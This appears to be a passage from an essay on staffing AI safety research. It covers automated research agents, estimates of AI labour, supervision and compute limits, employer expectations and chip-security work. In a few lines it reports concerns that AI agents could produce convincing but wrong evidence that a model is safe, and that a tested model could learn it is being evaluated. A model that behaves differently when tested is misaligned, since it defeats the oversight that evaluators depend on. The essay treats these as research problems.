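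The agents' main weakness was judging what to do next. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

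Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But both studies used Opus 4.8, so the contrast between them is still informative. An agent could quickly find out whether an idea had worked in the benchmark study, while in the open-ended projects it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer.

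Safety research requires many decisions of that kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. Developers can't test a dangerous model by deploying it, so they have to judge whether a safer test is a good substitute. They then have to combine many results that may share the same mistake.

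Suppose 20 studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are wrong is less than one in a trillion. But if there is a 5% chance that the same false assumption makes all 20 wrong, the risk is at least 5%, and a thousand more studies with that assumption would not reduce it below 5%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones. Copies of one model share their training, and that training rewards work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes a human rarely would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. These arguments don't establish how often such problems occur, but they suggest that a field with plenty of AI labour would still need people to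 check the AI's work, preferably people who don't all think alike.

### Twenty million researcher-equivalents

AI labour could become extremely plentiful. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). In a benchmark of AI engineering tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives

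10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes AI systems that do research as well as human experts and cost no more to run than today's systems. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were not that good. The estimate also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity goes to research. But even 1% of that capacity would provide 200,000 researcher-equivalents for safety, more than 300 times McAleese's count. At that scale, the number of AI researchers would probably matter less than other limits.

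Supervision is the most obvious one. If each of the 20 million produced one paper a year, McAleese's 604 researchers would each have about 33,000 papers to review. A researcher who did nothing else for 2,000 hours a year could spend less than four minutes on each. AI reviewers could reject some of the papers first. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as the human experts. But both papers in the study deserved rejection, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good one.

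Computing power is another limit. If every researcher-equivalent ran one 30-minute experiment a day, like those in the benchmark study, they would need about 417,000 chips running continuously. Those experiments trained very small models. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment use far more computing power.

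Many of the AI researchers would also duplicate each other's work. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods that agents proposed in the benchmark study used the same basic approach. A million copies of one model may therefore contribute much less than a million people with different training and interests.

#### How checking affects the number of people

A rough formula shows how these limits affect staffing. Let W be the number of people who would be needed without AI, h the share of the work that people still do themselves, and c the hours they spend checking for every hour of work that agents take over. The number of people needed is then

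W × (h + (1 − h) × c)

If W is 3,000, one version of "a few thousand", the results are:

| Share of work people still do | 0.1 hours of checking | 0.3 hours | 0.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,650 | 1,950 | 2,400 |
| 20% | 840 | 1,320 | 2,040 |
| 5% | 435 | 1,005 | 1,860 |

The values of h and c are only examples, but they show that checking matters more as agents do more of the research. When people do 5% of the work, slow checking requires more than four times as many people as fast checking. Better tools for checking research could therefore save more labour than better research agents.

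W may not stay at 3,000 either. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI research was fully automated, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Safety researchers would then have many more systems to examine each year.

That calculation depends on the returns to research effort, which measure whether a growing AI workforce can more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the returns are above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but in two of them the 90% range extends well below 1. Their model also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. If progress did accelerate that much, a researcher who needs five years to become a supervisor would finish training too late, so the field would depend on people who were already experienced.

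### What employers expect

The hiring managers and research leads MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected automation to raise the standard for human researchers. Some teams at frontier developers said their working methods had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were starting to let agents build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed when code was badly designed and could explain how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite.

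Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They thought research judgement, strategy and the ability to direct AI systems would become more valuable. Most of the technical organisations mainly wanted iterators, who are good at running experiments, but expected demand for connectors, who devise new research directions, to grow within two years.

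These are predictions from 23 interviews, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was. The predictions are at least consistent with the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents could run the experiments but were bad at choosing them.

If the employers are right, their own hiring could worsen the shortage of supervisors. Junior researchers usually develop judgement by running experiments and having someone more experienced criticise their work. An organisation that gives those experiments to AI agents saves its senior staff some time now, but it may have fewer senior staff in five years. Fellowships could compensate by asking newcomers to find the errors in agents' research and choose the next experiment. There isn't yet evidence on whether people learn as much that way.

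### Is chip design changing in the same way?

The evidence is much weaker for chips. Chan and colleagues say AI already helps with chip design, citing AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges blocks of circuitry on a chip. That is one task in a long process, and it doesn't show that design teams need fewer engineers.

Some hardware-security work resembles research that agents do well. A verification engineer can run a simulation to see whether a circuit gives the right output, or use a formal tool to check a proof. An agent could use the same feedback to try hundreds of corrections overnight. Deciding what to prove is harder to automate. An agent might prove that a chip never releases its key through software, but an attacker could still read the key from the chip's power use.

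Physical work would change more slowly. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. An AI agent can't shorten the months a factory needs to make a chip, and somebody still has to drill into an enclosure to test its sensors.

Suppose AI halved the labour for the guarantee processor, the record of computations and the automatic checks in Petrie and Aarne's design, but saved none on the enclosure. The project would then need about 27 to 51 person-years instead of 52 to 92. It would still occupy much of a field with only a few dozen FTEs outside the chip vendors. Most of the labour saved would be that of circuit designers and programmers, so specialists in physical tampering would make up a larger share of the people needed.

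### Could a larger field do harm?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots commercially successful. Automated safety research could have a similar effect, because agents that search for ways to reduce deception could search for ways to improve coding if somebody changed the benchmark.

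One reply is that safety researchers are too few to make much difference to the speed of AI development. Suppose a company with 1,000 capabilities researchers hires 30 safety researchers, and a third of their work also improves capabilities. That adds the equivalent of ten capabilities researchers, or 1%, while the 30 hires might double the size of a small safety team.

This reply is sound for ordinary research but weaker for exceptional ideas, because a single technique can matter more than years of routine work. Defenders can answer that companies have a strong incentive to find profitable techniques themselves, so safety researchers bring them forward by months at most. Neither side has good measurements. A funder worried about this could favour work with less commercial value, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, AI control or attacks on secure hardware, though a good test can still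 help a developer see what to improve.

The other objection is that rapid growth lowers quality, because newcomers can overwhelm the few experienced people who supervise and check their work.

Machine learning as a whole has already had this problem. Kirgis and colleagues describe how the growth in conference submissions has left many papers with reviewers who are inexperienced or work on other subjects. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Growth isn't the only possible cause of this inconsistency, since the 2014 experiment preceded most of the recent expansion.

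A weak paper can do more damage in AI safety than in many other fields, where people would ignore it, because a developer might rely on it when deciding whether to release a model. But a larger field can also catch more mistakes, if some of its members spend their time repeating experiments and criticising other people's methods. Expanding that kind of work first would probably be safest. It requires the ability to judge research but not to invent new research directions, so more of the experienced engineers and scientists in other fields might be able to do it.
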